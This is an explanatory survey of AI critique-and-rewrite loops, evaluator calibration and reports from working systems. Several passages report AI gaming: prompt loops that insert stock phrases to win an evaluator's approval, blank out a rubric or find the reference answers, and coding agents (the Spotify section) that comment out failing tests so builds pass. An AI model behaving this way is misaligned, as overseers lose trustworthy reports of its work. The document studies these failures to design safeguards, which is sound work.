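| Average gain in score | Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated ordinary revision | 0.90 | 0.55 |
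| Repeated revision aimed at the reviewer | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Ordinary revision achieved more than half the gain of the loop that aimed to manipulate the reviewer. An author who follows an AI reviewer's advice for several rounds may therefore get an inflated score without trying to manipulate the reviewer. However, some of these revisions may have made the papers clearer.

The written reviews suggest that some of the gain doesn't reflect better papers. One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 with the same experiments and results. Three of the six original criticisms disappeared and the other three became milder, although the rewrite hadn't resolved any of them scientifically. These rewrites satisfied the wording of the critique without fixing the problems behind it. Criticism became harsher in 31.6% of rounds, but scores sometimes rose anyway because the reviewer gave more weight to new praise. Scores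 for papers that lacked important experiments tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5, so the reviewers still responded to some real weaknesses.

### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, restricted the changes even further, with a loop that reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. The main experiment used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. To separate real changes from noise, the researchers had each paper reviewed eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the new one, and counted a success only if the scores rose significantly.

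Each abstract was reworded in three ways, and at least one succeeded for about 38% of papers. If rewording had no effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still count up to about 14% of papers as successes after three attempts, so chance can't explain most of the result. Among the papers for which rewording succeeded, scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages overstate the typical gain because they exclude the papers for which rewording failed.

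The scores for individual criteria are the best evidence in these studies that wording can mislead an AI reviewer. Ratings for soundness, which covers the quality of the methods and evidence, rose more than ratings for presentation, even though the methods and evidence hadn't changed. The new abstracts were also no more fluent by an automatic measure. One of the three approaches deliberately exaggerated the paper's claims, but rewording that kept the original meaning could also raise scores.

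The effect was weaker on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The most effective approach succeeded for four of them with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and chance alone could produce one success in 20. These papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the model read.

### The missing human reviews

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Hatzel and colleagues had people review the rewritten papers. Li and colleagues assume that human reviewers would judge the papers about the same with either abstract, but they don't test this. So it is hard to say how much of each gain came from clearer writing and how much from gaming the AI reviewer. Even cosmetic edits can help a reader, and the rewrites in Hatzel and colleagues' constrained setting often reorganized the text, which can make an argument much easier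 to follow.

Baumann and colleagues printed AI reviews of their own paper in an appendix. GPT-5.1's review gave the paper 8 out of 10 but included the criticism that no experts had compared the original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which.

Hatzel and colleagues agree that human reviews of the edited papers would be the best test, but call it virtually impossible. That may be true within a real conference, where each paper gets one decision. In a separate study, researchers could pay experts to review a mixture of original and rewritten papers, with no expert seeing both versions of the same paper, much as Jane Pan and colleagues did with college essays. They would need many papers, because human reviewers agree so little. They would also need to compare each rewritten paper with its original to catch invented experiments.

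## Tuning the evaluator to agree with people

The AI reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' study scored research papers about two to three points higher than human reviewers did. Before using an evaluator to guide a loop, a developer can try to close such a gap through *calibration*, which means adjusting the evaluator until its scores agree with those of chosen human raters.

### The calibration loop and its measures

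Calibration is also a loop, but it rewrites the evaluator's instructions instead of a draft:

1. Collect a set of drafts and have people score them with the evaluator's rubric.
2. Run the evaluator on the same drafts and measure how closely its scores match.
3. Read the drafts on which they differ, along with the evaluator's reasons, and look for a common cause.
4. Change the rubric or the prompt to address that cause, then go back to step 2.
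5. When agreement stops improving, test the evaluator on scored drafts that played no part in the changes.

The last step is needed because every change responds to particular drafts. A rule that corrects the score of one odd notice may not help with the next hundred, or may make their scores less accurate. It also helps to have two people score some of the drafts separately. If they give the same score only 60% of the time, an evaluator that matches one of them 55% of the time has little room to improve.

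*Exact agreement* is the share of drafts to which the evaluator and the human raters give the same score. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between their scores. Suppose people have scored five of the water company's notices from 1 to 5, and the company tries two evaluators.

| Notice | People | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
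| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Evaluator A matches people on notices 2 and 4, so its exact agreement is 2/5, or 40%. Its mean absolute error is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Evaluator B matches people on notices 1 and 5, so its exact agreement is also 40%. Its mean absolute error is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.6.

Both evaluators get the same results, but B gives every notice a 3, so no threshold would make it useful. A ranks the notices exactly as people do but scores the better ones too high. With a threshold of 4, A would release notices 1, 3 and 5, while people would release only notice 3. Raising the threshold to 5 would fix this. A developer should therefore also check whether the evaluator ranks drafts correctly and how many bad ones it would pass.

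### Six rounds of calibration

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports six rounds of calibration for an evaluator that rates code from 1 to 5. The test set was 54 folders of source code. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
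| 3 | Score caps for server code that leaks memory | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The four rewordings in rounds 2 to 5 did not improve exact agreement. One of the evaluator's mistakes suggests why. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. The evaluator had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped. Capping the score for a specific fault bypasses that kind of misjudgement, but it can only change the scores of items with that fault.

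Round 6 kept the rubric from round 5 but had the evaluator write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its answer in sequence, so reasons written after the score can't affect it. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 points over round 5. Only the order changed between the two rounds, but round 5 had the worst result of all the rounds, so some of the gain may reflect bad luck in round 5.

The gain over the original rubric is 5.6 points, or three items out of 54. Even if those were the only three items whose result changed, chance alone would move all three in the same direction one time in four. Each figure also comes from a single run. The average error fell too, so asking for reasons first is worth trying, especially as it takes almost no extra effort. But one successful change is weak support for Wahi's broader conclusion that constraints on the output work where advice in the rubric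 fails.

Most of the reference scores also came from a model. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 items and resolved their disagreements by consensus. A strong model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The table therefore mostly shows how well one model agrees with another.

A prompt tuned on 15 items reached 80% exact agreement on them, but only 51.9% on all 54. If it still matched 12 of those 15 in the full test, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to those 15 items. The switch from human to model labels could also explain some of it. Having engineers score a sample of the 39 would help separate the two causes.

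### Reading the evaluator's logs

The engineer at Anthropic who built whole applications with a critique-and-rewrite loop calibrated the evaluator mostly by reading. For web design, the prompt included example designs with detailed score breakdowns. According to the engineer, the examples brought the evaluator's judgements closer to the engineer's own preferences and made its scores drift less from round to round.

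Testing working software took more effort. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer read its logs, picked out judgements that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, although the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

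A log can show why the evaluator missed a bug, which a score can't. An evaluator that never opened a menu needs a different correction from one that opened it, saw the bug and excused it. This method also calibrates the evaluator on work the loop produced, which Wahi's fixed set of repositories didn't do. But one person decides whether it has worked, and nobody measures agreement or tests the evaluator on new items. A second person could score a sample without reading the evaluator's reasons, which are written to sound convincing.

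### Studies in which revising the rubric helped

*Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had far more human scores to work with than Wahi. Its data covered ten short-answer school questions, each with about 1,300 to 1,800 human-scored student answers. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote a rubric for a question and used it to score about 100 answers. GPT-5.4 then analyzed the errors and revised the general rules for writing rubrics. The system kept the new rules only if they improved agreement with the human scores on a separate set of answers, and the researchers reserved another set for the final test.

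They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It penalises an error of two points four times as heavily as an error of one. Agreement improved in 27 of 30 runs, with a median gain of 31%. Some of that gain came from fixing poor initial rubrics, since 19 of the 30 produced worse agreement than no rubric. After revision, 24 of the 30 produced better agreement than no rubric.

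Rubrics written by human experts also did worse than no rubric on four of the ten questions. They used phrases that people can interpret but models apply inconsistently, such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text". The revised rubrics listed specific elements that an answer should contain. Wang and colleagues claim only that the revised rubrics suit a model better, not that they are better in general.

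One question required judging how critical the student's stance was, which is hard to reduce to a list of elements. In one run, the evaluator gave a 1 to 51 answers that people had given a 0, and revising the rubric reduced this to 9. But the number of answers it gave a 0 when people had given a 1 rose from 11 to 82, and overall agreement fell. A rubric that counts elements may also be easier to game in a critique-and-rewrite loop. The students wrote their answers without seeing the rubric, whereas in a loop the critique can list exactly what the generator should insert.

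*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics without human scores. The system generates five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. To test this, the researchers scored eight other models' answers with both the generated rubric and one written by human experts. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.364 for the initial rubric to 0.408 after one round of revision and 0.428 after two.

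The largest single gain came from looking in advance for ways to game the rubric. A model deliberately writes bad answers that the current rubric might pass. Another model call, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the answer's faults. The system then turns any faults the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.

Agreement with expert rubrics is different from agreement with people's choices. On a deliberately difficult set of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the one people preferred 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best competing method scored 59.3%, and the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues also assume that the strong model's answers are usually better than the weak model's, so comparing the two won't reveal a fault that both share.

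Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, learned rubrics from human writing instead of human scores. They removed a section from a good research paper, had a model rewrite it, and compared the result with the original. Evaluators asked only to pick the better version chose the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Evaluators given an ordinary model-generated rubric chose the model's text every time.

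The researchers then revised the instructions for generating rubrics so that the human sections would score higher. They used eight papers for revision and five for validation. On the validation papers, the human sections initially scored 4.2 points lower than the model's, but after five revisions they scored 2.76 points higher. The first rubrics had rewarded sections that repeated material from all over the paper, while the later ones rewarded selection and economy. This change seems sensible, but five papers are few, and a rubric can favour human text by rewarding signs of authorship unrelated to quality. The researchers instructed the revising model to avoid such signs, but it may not have done so.

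*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tests a system for improving prompts on tasks such as mathematics problems, so its gains don't show that an evaluator can come to agree better with people. Two of its precautions would still be useful for calibration. The system selects prompts using data withheld from the model that proposes the changes, and it can freeze chosen sections of a prompt. A developer could freeze the definition of a passing score so that no revision could improve agreement by changing it. However, Acharya and colleagues point out that changes elsewhere in the prompt can still affect how a model applies frozen text.

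These results don't contradict Wahi's. Wang and colleagues started with a small model and mostly poor rubrics, so there was more to gain, and they had enough human scores to detect modest improvements. They also rejected revisions that didn't help on a separate set of answers. Tkachenko and colleagues measured agreement with other rubrics, and Li and colleagues measured whether human text came out ahead. Wahi's experiment shows only that four particular rewordings failed to help one evaluator on a small test.

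### Training the evaluator on what its advice achieves

An evaluator can score drafts correctly and still give advice that the generator can't use. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first compared small and large models as evaluators, with the same generator revising the drafts. The larger evaluators wrote critiques that looked better on their own, but on average these critiques improved the drafts only slightly more than the smaller evaluators' critiques did. Larger generators made much better use of the same critiques.

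They therefore trained an evaluator on the effects of its advice. For each draft, the evaluator writes four critiques, and the same generator revises the draft once with each. A separate model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It checks whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives the whole exchange a score from 1 to 10. Training makes each critique more or less likely according to

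advantage = (its score − average score of the four) / standard deviation of the four scores.

If four critiques score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6. Training reinforces the critique that scored 8 and discourages the two that scored 5. All four critiques concern the same draft, so an easy task can't make a critique look good.

The researchers tested the trained evaluator on writing tasks, with a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the generator. First drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

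| Feedback before the revision | Gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critique from the untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 |
| Critique from the trained evaluator | 2.78 |

About a third of the trained evaluator's gain would have come from a second attempt without a critique. The rest seems to depend on advice about the particular draft, since the same evaluator's critique of a different draft helped less than no critique. Training only on the quality of the final revision gave a gain of 2.11, and training only on the quality of the critique gave 1.90, so checking that the advice caused the improvement seems to help.

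As the generator improves, old advice may become redundant and harder advice may become usable. Kim and colleagues therefore ran three rounds in which they updated the evaluator against the current generator, then trained the generator to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts. The final generator's first drafts scored 76.72, compared with 75.96 when the evaluator stayed fixed while the generator trained. A blind comparison on 50 prompts is better evidence than this small difference in scores. The majority vote of three students favoured the alternating version on 36 prompts and the fixed-evaluator version on 5.

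### What could stop the two from drifting together

Joint training risks teaching the evaluator to suggest easy changes and the generator to make them, so that both earn high scores while readers see little improvement. Rewarding compliance makes this more likely unless something outside the pair checks that the changes matter.

In Kim and colleagues' system, gpt-oss-120B provides this check, and its weights never change. The other two models therefore can't make it more lenient, but they can learn what it overrates. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it chose the same best critique for 89.5% of drafts. This suggests that the rewards aren't peculiar to one scoring model, although two models may share a preference that readers don't. The students' ratings are the best evidence that the other two models hadn't drifted far after three rounds, but they can't rule out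 a later decline like the one the over-optimisation curve describes.

Li and colleagues use human writing as a fixed standard. After each round of training, they learn new rubrics based on the remaining differences between the generator's text and the human originals, so a generator that has learned to satisfy the old rubrics is then judged by new ones. They trained the generator on the first two sets of rubrics and kept the third for testing. In the table, GPT-5.6, which did not guide the training, applies the rubrics, and the human sections always score 10.

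| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Generator after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The generator gained 3.2 points on the first rubrics but only 1.2 on the third, which it had never trained on, so some of the larger gain may come from satisfying particular criteria. Training probably did improve the writing, though. In a small blind comparison of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained generator's version 16 times and the untrained generator's twice.

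Under the second rubrics, eight of the ten models tested ranked above the human authors. These rubrics were meant to expose the faults that remained after one round of training, which other models may not have. So an evaluator's agreement with people can depend on whose drafts it scores and which model applies the rubric.

Li and colleagues propose to stop when rubric learning no longer finds a gap between human and model text. But a gap may remain that the system has become too weak to find. When they tried Muse Spark 1.1 as the rubric reviser, it struggled to find rubrics that favoured human sections, though two other models managed to. Periodic comparisons by people would help show whether the generator is good or the evaluator is weak.

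### Calibrating on the loop's own drafts

The main limit of calibration is that an evaluator that agrees with people on ordinary drafts may not agree with them on drafts rewritten to raise its score. In the college essay experiment, GPT-3.5 and human raters gave the original essays similar scores but disagreed about the rewrites. Calibrating on only the original essays would not have revealed this disagreement.

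The evaluator's agreement with people can fall sharply between first and final drafts even if the evaluator doesn't change. Suppose 5% of first drafts contain an invented source, and the evaluator misjudges all of them but agrees with people on 95% of the others. Its agreement on first drafts is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If requests for evidence in the critiques lead the generator to invent sources in half of the final drafts, agreement on those drafts falls to 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%.

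A developer should therefore run the whole loop and have people rate drafts from every round blind, with the brief and enough time to check facts. If the evaluator scores drafts one point higher than people do in every round, raising the threshold may be enough. A gap that grows from round to round suggests gaming, so the developer needs to find out which changes are raising the scores without improving the drafts, then change the rubric or add an independent check.

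Each change to the evaluator also changes the drafts, so one such check isn't enough. The Anthropic engineer found that a phrase about "museum quality" in the criteria made designs look more alike. A revised rubric may remove one kind of padding and encourage another. After a substantial change to the rubric, the evaluator or the generator, the developer should run the loop again, have people score a new sample, and keep some of those drafts out of further tuning.

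Drafts that passed the gate deserve the most attention, because those are the ones readers will see. A small sample can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If people check 30 randomly chosen drafts that passed and find them all good, up to about 10% of such drafts could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 drafts, all good.

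## Reports from working systems

Several companies and developers have described what happened when they used critique-and-rewrite loops in their daily work. These reports can show that a failure occurs outside an experiment, but not how often, because the writers choose which incidents to describe and rarely count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The reports are also weak evidence about causes, because developers often change the model, the prompts and the checks together without running the old version alongside the new one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Spotify also sell the tools they describe.

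### Anthropic's web designs

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of two loops, one for web designs and one for whole applications. In the design loop, an evaluator scored each page on coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use. The first two criteria counted for more because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator opened the page in a browser, clicked through it and took screenshots before writing its critique. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds, which could take four hours. After each evaluation, the generator had to decide whether to refine the design or start again in a different style.

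Scores rose, then levelled off. The engineer generally liked later designs better but regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one. The designs also became more complicated as the generator responded to the critiques.

The generator had the criteria from the start, and even its first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without them. This fits the experiments in which a better first prompt produced much of the loop's apparent gain. It also suggests another reason why the phrase "museum quality" made the designs more alike. The phrase may have worked as a style instruction in the generator's prompt, even without the evaluator's feedback.

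One example supports allowing many rounds. By the ninth round, a loop designing a website for a Dutch art museum had produced a polished but predictable dark page. In the tenth, it replaced that page with a three-dimensional room that had paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. A limit of three rounds would have stopped the loop before it reached this design. But the engineer picked this example because it was striking, and ten independent drafts might have included something just as unusual.

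### Anthropic's applications

For applications, a third model call expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator then built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. The third stage of one project had 27 test criteria. Once the stage was built, the evaluator used the running program as a customer would. If any score fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults.

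The evaluator in Anthropic's 2024 sample code kept adding demands. Agreeing on the tests in advance makes this harder, but it also lets the generator help write the tests it must pass. If the evaluator accepts easy criteria, the check is weakened before any work begins.

The engineer asked both the full system and a single agent for a program that lets people make simple video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. The full system's games worked, although a character could overlap with a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

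*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a set of notes on the account, lists two of the faults the evaluator found, both as definite as failed software tests. A rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

The comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The full system also had a specification with 16 features, and it cost over 20 times as much. For $200, the developer could have run the single agent about 22 times and kept the best result. Giving the single agent the same specification would have been another useful control. Also, only one developer judged the quality, based on one pair of programs.

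A hard minimum for each criterion can't stop an evaluator from passing work despite real faults, as this one did before tuning, because the evaluator also sets the scores. A program could catch some of these cases by failing any stage in which the evaluator recorded a failed test, even if the evaluator passed that stage overall.

### A smaller role for the evaluator

The engineer later tried to simplify the system. Removing many parts at once gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one part at a time. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the Opus 4.5 used in the first version. The new model could build an application without dividing the work into stages, so the evaluator checked the program only at the end of a build.

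The engineer judged that the evaluator had become a needless expense on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but still helped with harder ones. Building a music production program on request took about four hours and $124. In its first check, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing.

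That button technically satisfies a requirement for audio recording but doesn't serve its purpose. An evaluator that only looked at the screen could have passed it. Claude, the evaluator here, found the fault by using the program. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback was of little use for judging how the music sounded.

### Gaming in Wahi's prompt-rewriting loops

Wahi describes loops that ran for several months in 2026 on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment. Like Rao and Callison-Burch's loop, they rewrote prompts instead of documents. Each loop ran a prompt on a set of test cases, changed the prompt and kept the change if the score didn't fall.

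In one compliance task, a system had to identify a faulty clause and explain what was wrong with it. An evaluator compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The evaluator was more likely to pass explanations that used certain terms, so the loop added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at finding faulty clauses.

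Some of the increase may come from explanations that deserved to pass originally, since Wahi also reports that the evaluator rejected a valid explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. The two percentages also can't describe the same number of cases, because no compliance suite has more than 19 cases and no number up to 19 can produce both. The incident is therefore poor evidence about the size of the effect, but it is still a convincing example of gaming, because the loop added the same words to every explanation whatever the clause said.

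In another incident, the evaluator worked correctly but the reference label was wrong. A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant when an expected piece of text was missing from its records. The system correctly reported that one such contract lacked required tax clauses, but the evaluator followed the label and counted this as an error. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score but made the system worse at checking contracts.

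A third incident involved an evaluator that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop replaced the evaluator's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the evaluator began to return prose without scores. The program that read its answers recorded every missing score as a 3. These 3s were on average closer to the reference scores than the evaluator's original ratings, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the placeholder. A person noticed the problem later. The incident is a real example of the weakness in the water company's Evaluator B.

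In some early runs, agents also found the reference answers, and one system that honestly passed 68.1% of its cases scored 100%.

### Mechanical checks, held-out cases and impossible cases

Wahi's remedy is to let the evaluator advise while *mechanical checks*, fixed rules that a program applies, have the final say. Each attempt to improve a prompt goes through the following steps:

1. One model call reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, without proposing new wording.
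2. A second drafts a small change to the prompt.
3. Mechanical checks reject the change if it adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the system to use tools it shouldn't need, or alters the required output format.
4. An evaluator judges whether the change is clear and likely to work on new cases.
5. The system applies the change, reruns the test cases and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

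When a draft is rejected, the system returns it for revision with the reason. After three attempts, the system stops and restores the last good prompt. The evaluator's approval cannot override a failed mechanical check.

This order also saves money. In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, drafting the change and evaluating it took about 15,000 tokens (pieces of text a few characters long), while running the test cases took about 45 million. Mechanical checks cost almost nothing and can remove bad changes before the test cases are run.

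The evaluator also checks for memorised answers. It rejects any added passage that copies ten or more consecutive words from a test case. It then has to judge whether a new rule would still be correct if every test case were different. A contract limit taken from company policy would still be correct, but a limit inferred from three failed cases might not be. The two rules can have identical wording, so no mechanical check can tell them apart.

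*Held-out cases* are test cases that the models proposing changes never see. Wahi sets them aside at the start and reveals only the overall pass rate. If performance improves on the visible cases but not on the held-out ones, the loop may have learned the visible cases instead of the task. In the 100-case run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of general improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and repeating a test without any change could move the result by one case. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the system set aside none of theirs.

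An *impossible case* is a test that a system can pass only by cheating. The first arose by accident, when an answer key required the system to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract. Some runs passed it, which showed that the agents had seen the answers. Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score.

The water company could apply the same idea to its document loop by writing a test brief with no phone number and a rubric that requires one. If a notice passes, either the generator has invented a number or the evaluator has missed the omission.

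These safeguards detect different faults. The table shows which would probably have caught each of Wahi's incidents.

| Incident | Mechanical checks on the change | Held-out cases | Impossible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | No | No, the phrases would raise those scores too | No |
| Wrong label | No | Only if the held-out labels were right | No |
| Empty rubric | Probably | No, the program would fill in 3s there too | No |
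| Reference answers found | Not reliably | Only if those answers were out of reach | Yes |

Wahi claims that held-out cases would reveal severe examples of the stock-phrase problem, but this seems wrong if the same evaluator scores them. Detecting the problem requires a held-out evaluator, a human reader or a separate measure of the real task. Wahi's system had such a measure, because it scored the detection of faulty clauses separately from the explanations.

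### The thirteen refusals and reversals

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counts 13 occasions on which the safeguards refused or reversed a change.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the system to use forbidden tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 |

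The six reversals are the strongest evidence for testing a change instead of relying on the evaluator's opinion of it. The evaluator had approved all six changes, yet one cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Smaller drops could have been noise, since Wahi ran each test only once.

Wahi overstates the result by describing all 13 as bad changes that the safeguards stopped. The loop had adopted one of them, the empty rubric, before a person caught it. The two changes with too many examples may have been good, because the generator's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed one. Wahi doesn't report how many useful changes the safeguards blocked, so the safeguards' overall effect on quality is unknown.

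Mechanical components can also be wrong, so giving one final authority is useful only if its rule is right. One of Wahi's checks compared the system's quotation with a reference quotation. It divided the number of words they shared by the number of words appearing in at least one of them, and required a score of at least 0.5. If the reference is 40 words long and the system quotes only the 18 that matter, the quotation scores 18 / 40 = 0.45 and fails. Another scoring program crashed when a system returned correct findings as a list instead of the expected format.

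Wahi marks three kinds of failure as open because they have no mechanical fix. In one, the evaluator treats a trivial fault as more serious than a major one. For example, an evaluator failed a system for missing a stray semicolon, even though the system had found an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. In another, the evaluator rejects a correct explanation because it differs from the reference.

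The three-attempt rule also has a weakness. The generator retains the evaluator's objections between attempts, so a change that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that evaluator. Wahi acknowledges this and calls the limit a mitigation.

The report has one author, covers one family of models and gives results from single runs, mostly on small suites. Wahi can't release the system, so nobody else can repeat the work. The report also doesn't compare the system with a simpler loop. It shows that these failures happen and explains them in useful detail, but other developers can learn little from its numbers about what to expect.

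### Spotify adds an evaluator and later removes it

Spotify uses coding agents to update thousands of software components. Its *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which programs first check the code's format, build it and run its tests. The agent can request these checks but isn't told which ones will run. If they pass, a language-model evaluator compares the change with the original request. The system submits the change for human review only if the evaluator also approves it.

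Spotify added the evaluator because some agents did work that nobody had requested, such as disabling unreliable tests. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report of a talk by two Spotify engineers, describes agents that commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java so that the code would build. These changes satisfied the mechanical checks without fixing the code. A generator can't talk its way past a mechanical check, but it can still game the check if it can edit the tests. Spotify's language-model evaluator helped protect the mechanical checks, whereas in Wahi's system the mechanical checks limited the evaluator.

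Spotify's evaluator rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, and the agents corrected their work in half of those. The evaluator therefore often changed the outcome, but Spotify had not yet measured its accuracy, so some of the rejected work may have been good.

ZenML's *Scaling AI-Driven Code Automation and Engineering Productivity at Spotify* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports a much larger gain, with the evaluator raising the success rate from 20–30% to about 80% in early versions. Spotify's own figures don't support a gain that large. Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes are good to begin with. The evaluator rejects 250, all of them bad, and the agents turn 125 of those into good changes. The system then submits 875 changes, and 425 of them (49%) are good. The 80% figure may come from an earlier version or include the effect of the builds and tests.

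The evaluator later proved too rigid and blocked valid changes, according to InfoQ. Spotify removed it as the models improved, but kept the builds and tests. The evaluator in Anthropic's system also had a smaller role with a stronger model. Neither company reports running the new model with and without the evaluator on the same large set of tasks, so the evidence for removing it is mostly the developers' experience.

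Spotify went from merging 1,000 of these changes in three months to merging 1,000 in ten days. This is evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't show that each change is good. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that developers using AI tools submit changes 76% more often, which leaves people with more to review. According to InfoQ, one response is to let the engineers in charge of an update approve their own changes. A company that relaxes human review while output grows has more reason to measure how many bad changes get through.

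### Evaluators that see too little or check too much

Spotify's evaluator read the request and the changed lines, but not the rest of the code. This may explain some of its mistakes, because another part of the program can depend on a change that looks unnecessary on its own.

A system that acts on a wrong critique can add a fault to a draft that had none. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), researchers withheld from an evaluator the material that the generator had to respect. Its critiques left the work worse on two of three sets of tasks and about the same on the third. On tasks that tested whether a model followed instructions, the results were worse than with no critique, and the harm grew with each round. A more capable evaluator didn't make up for the missing material.

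Evaluators can also raise false alarms when they have too much to check. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes evaluators for an educational AI service. The developers tried to reduce false alarms by using panels of evaluators, choosing a different model for each job and softening the rubrics. These measures weren't enough for evaluators that had to check every instruction in a conversation, including those in long system prompts and product-specific rules. The report recommends choosing the most important instructions and building a separate evaluator for each. In a rewriting loop, every false alarm would trigger an unnecessary rewrite.

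### A million lines of code at OpenAI

*Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that OpenAI built without any handwritten code. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to produce over a million lines. According to OpenAI, Codex reviewed each change, requested further reviews from other agents and revised the code until all of them approved it.

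The product shows that such a loop can support a large project, but its size is not evidence of its quality. gu-log's *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026), a retelling of OpenAI's account, reports that Codex copied outdated patterns from one part of the code to another. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning these up. They then wrote down general principles and had Codex search regularly for code that broke them. People still reviewed the resulting repairs, usually in less than a minute each.

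A gate that checks changes one at a time can miss this kind of decline. Copying an old pattern once may be harmless and even consistent with the surrounding code, so a reviewer has little reason to object, but 200 copies make the whole program harder to maintain. The regular searches catch such problems because they cover the accumulated code instead of the latest change.

### Games that look right but don't work

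In *CreativeGame*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a loop that produces up to three versions of each browser game. They found that language-model evaluators tended to give every game about 7 out of 10, so they gave the model's creativity rating a weight of only 0.15, out of 0.90 for all the signals that can raise the score. Most of the rest depends on whether the game contains the planned rules and how those rules differ from those of existing games. A game that fails its technical test loses half its score.

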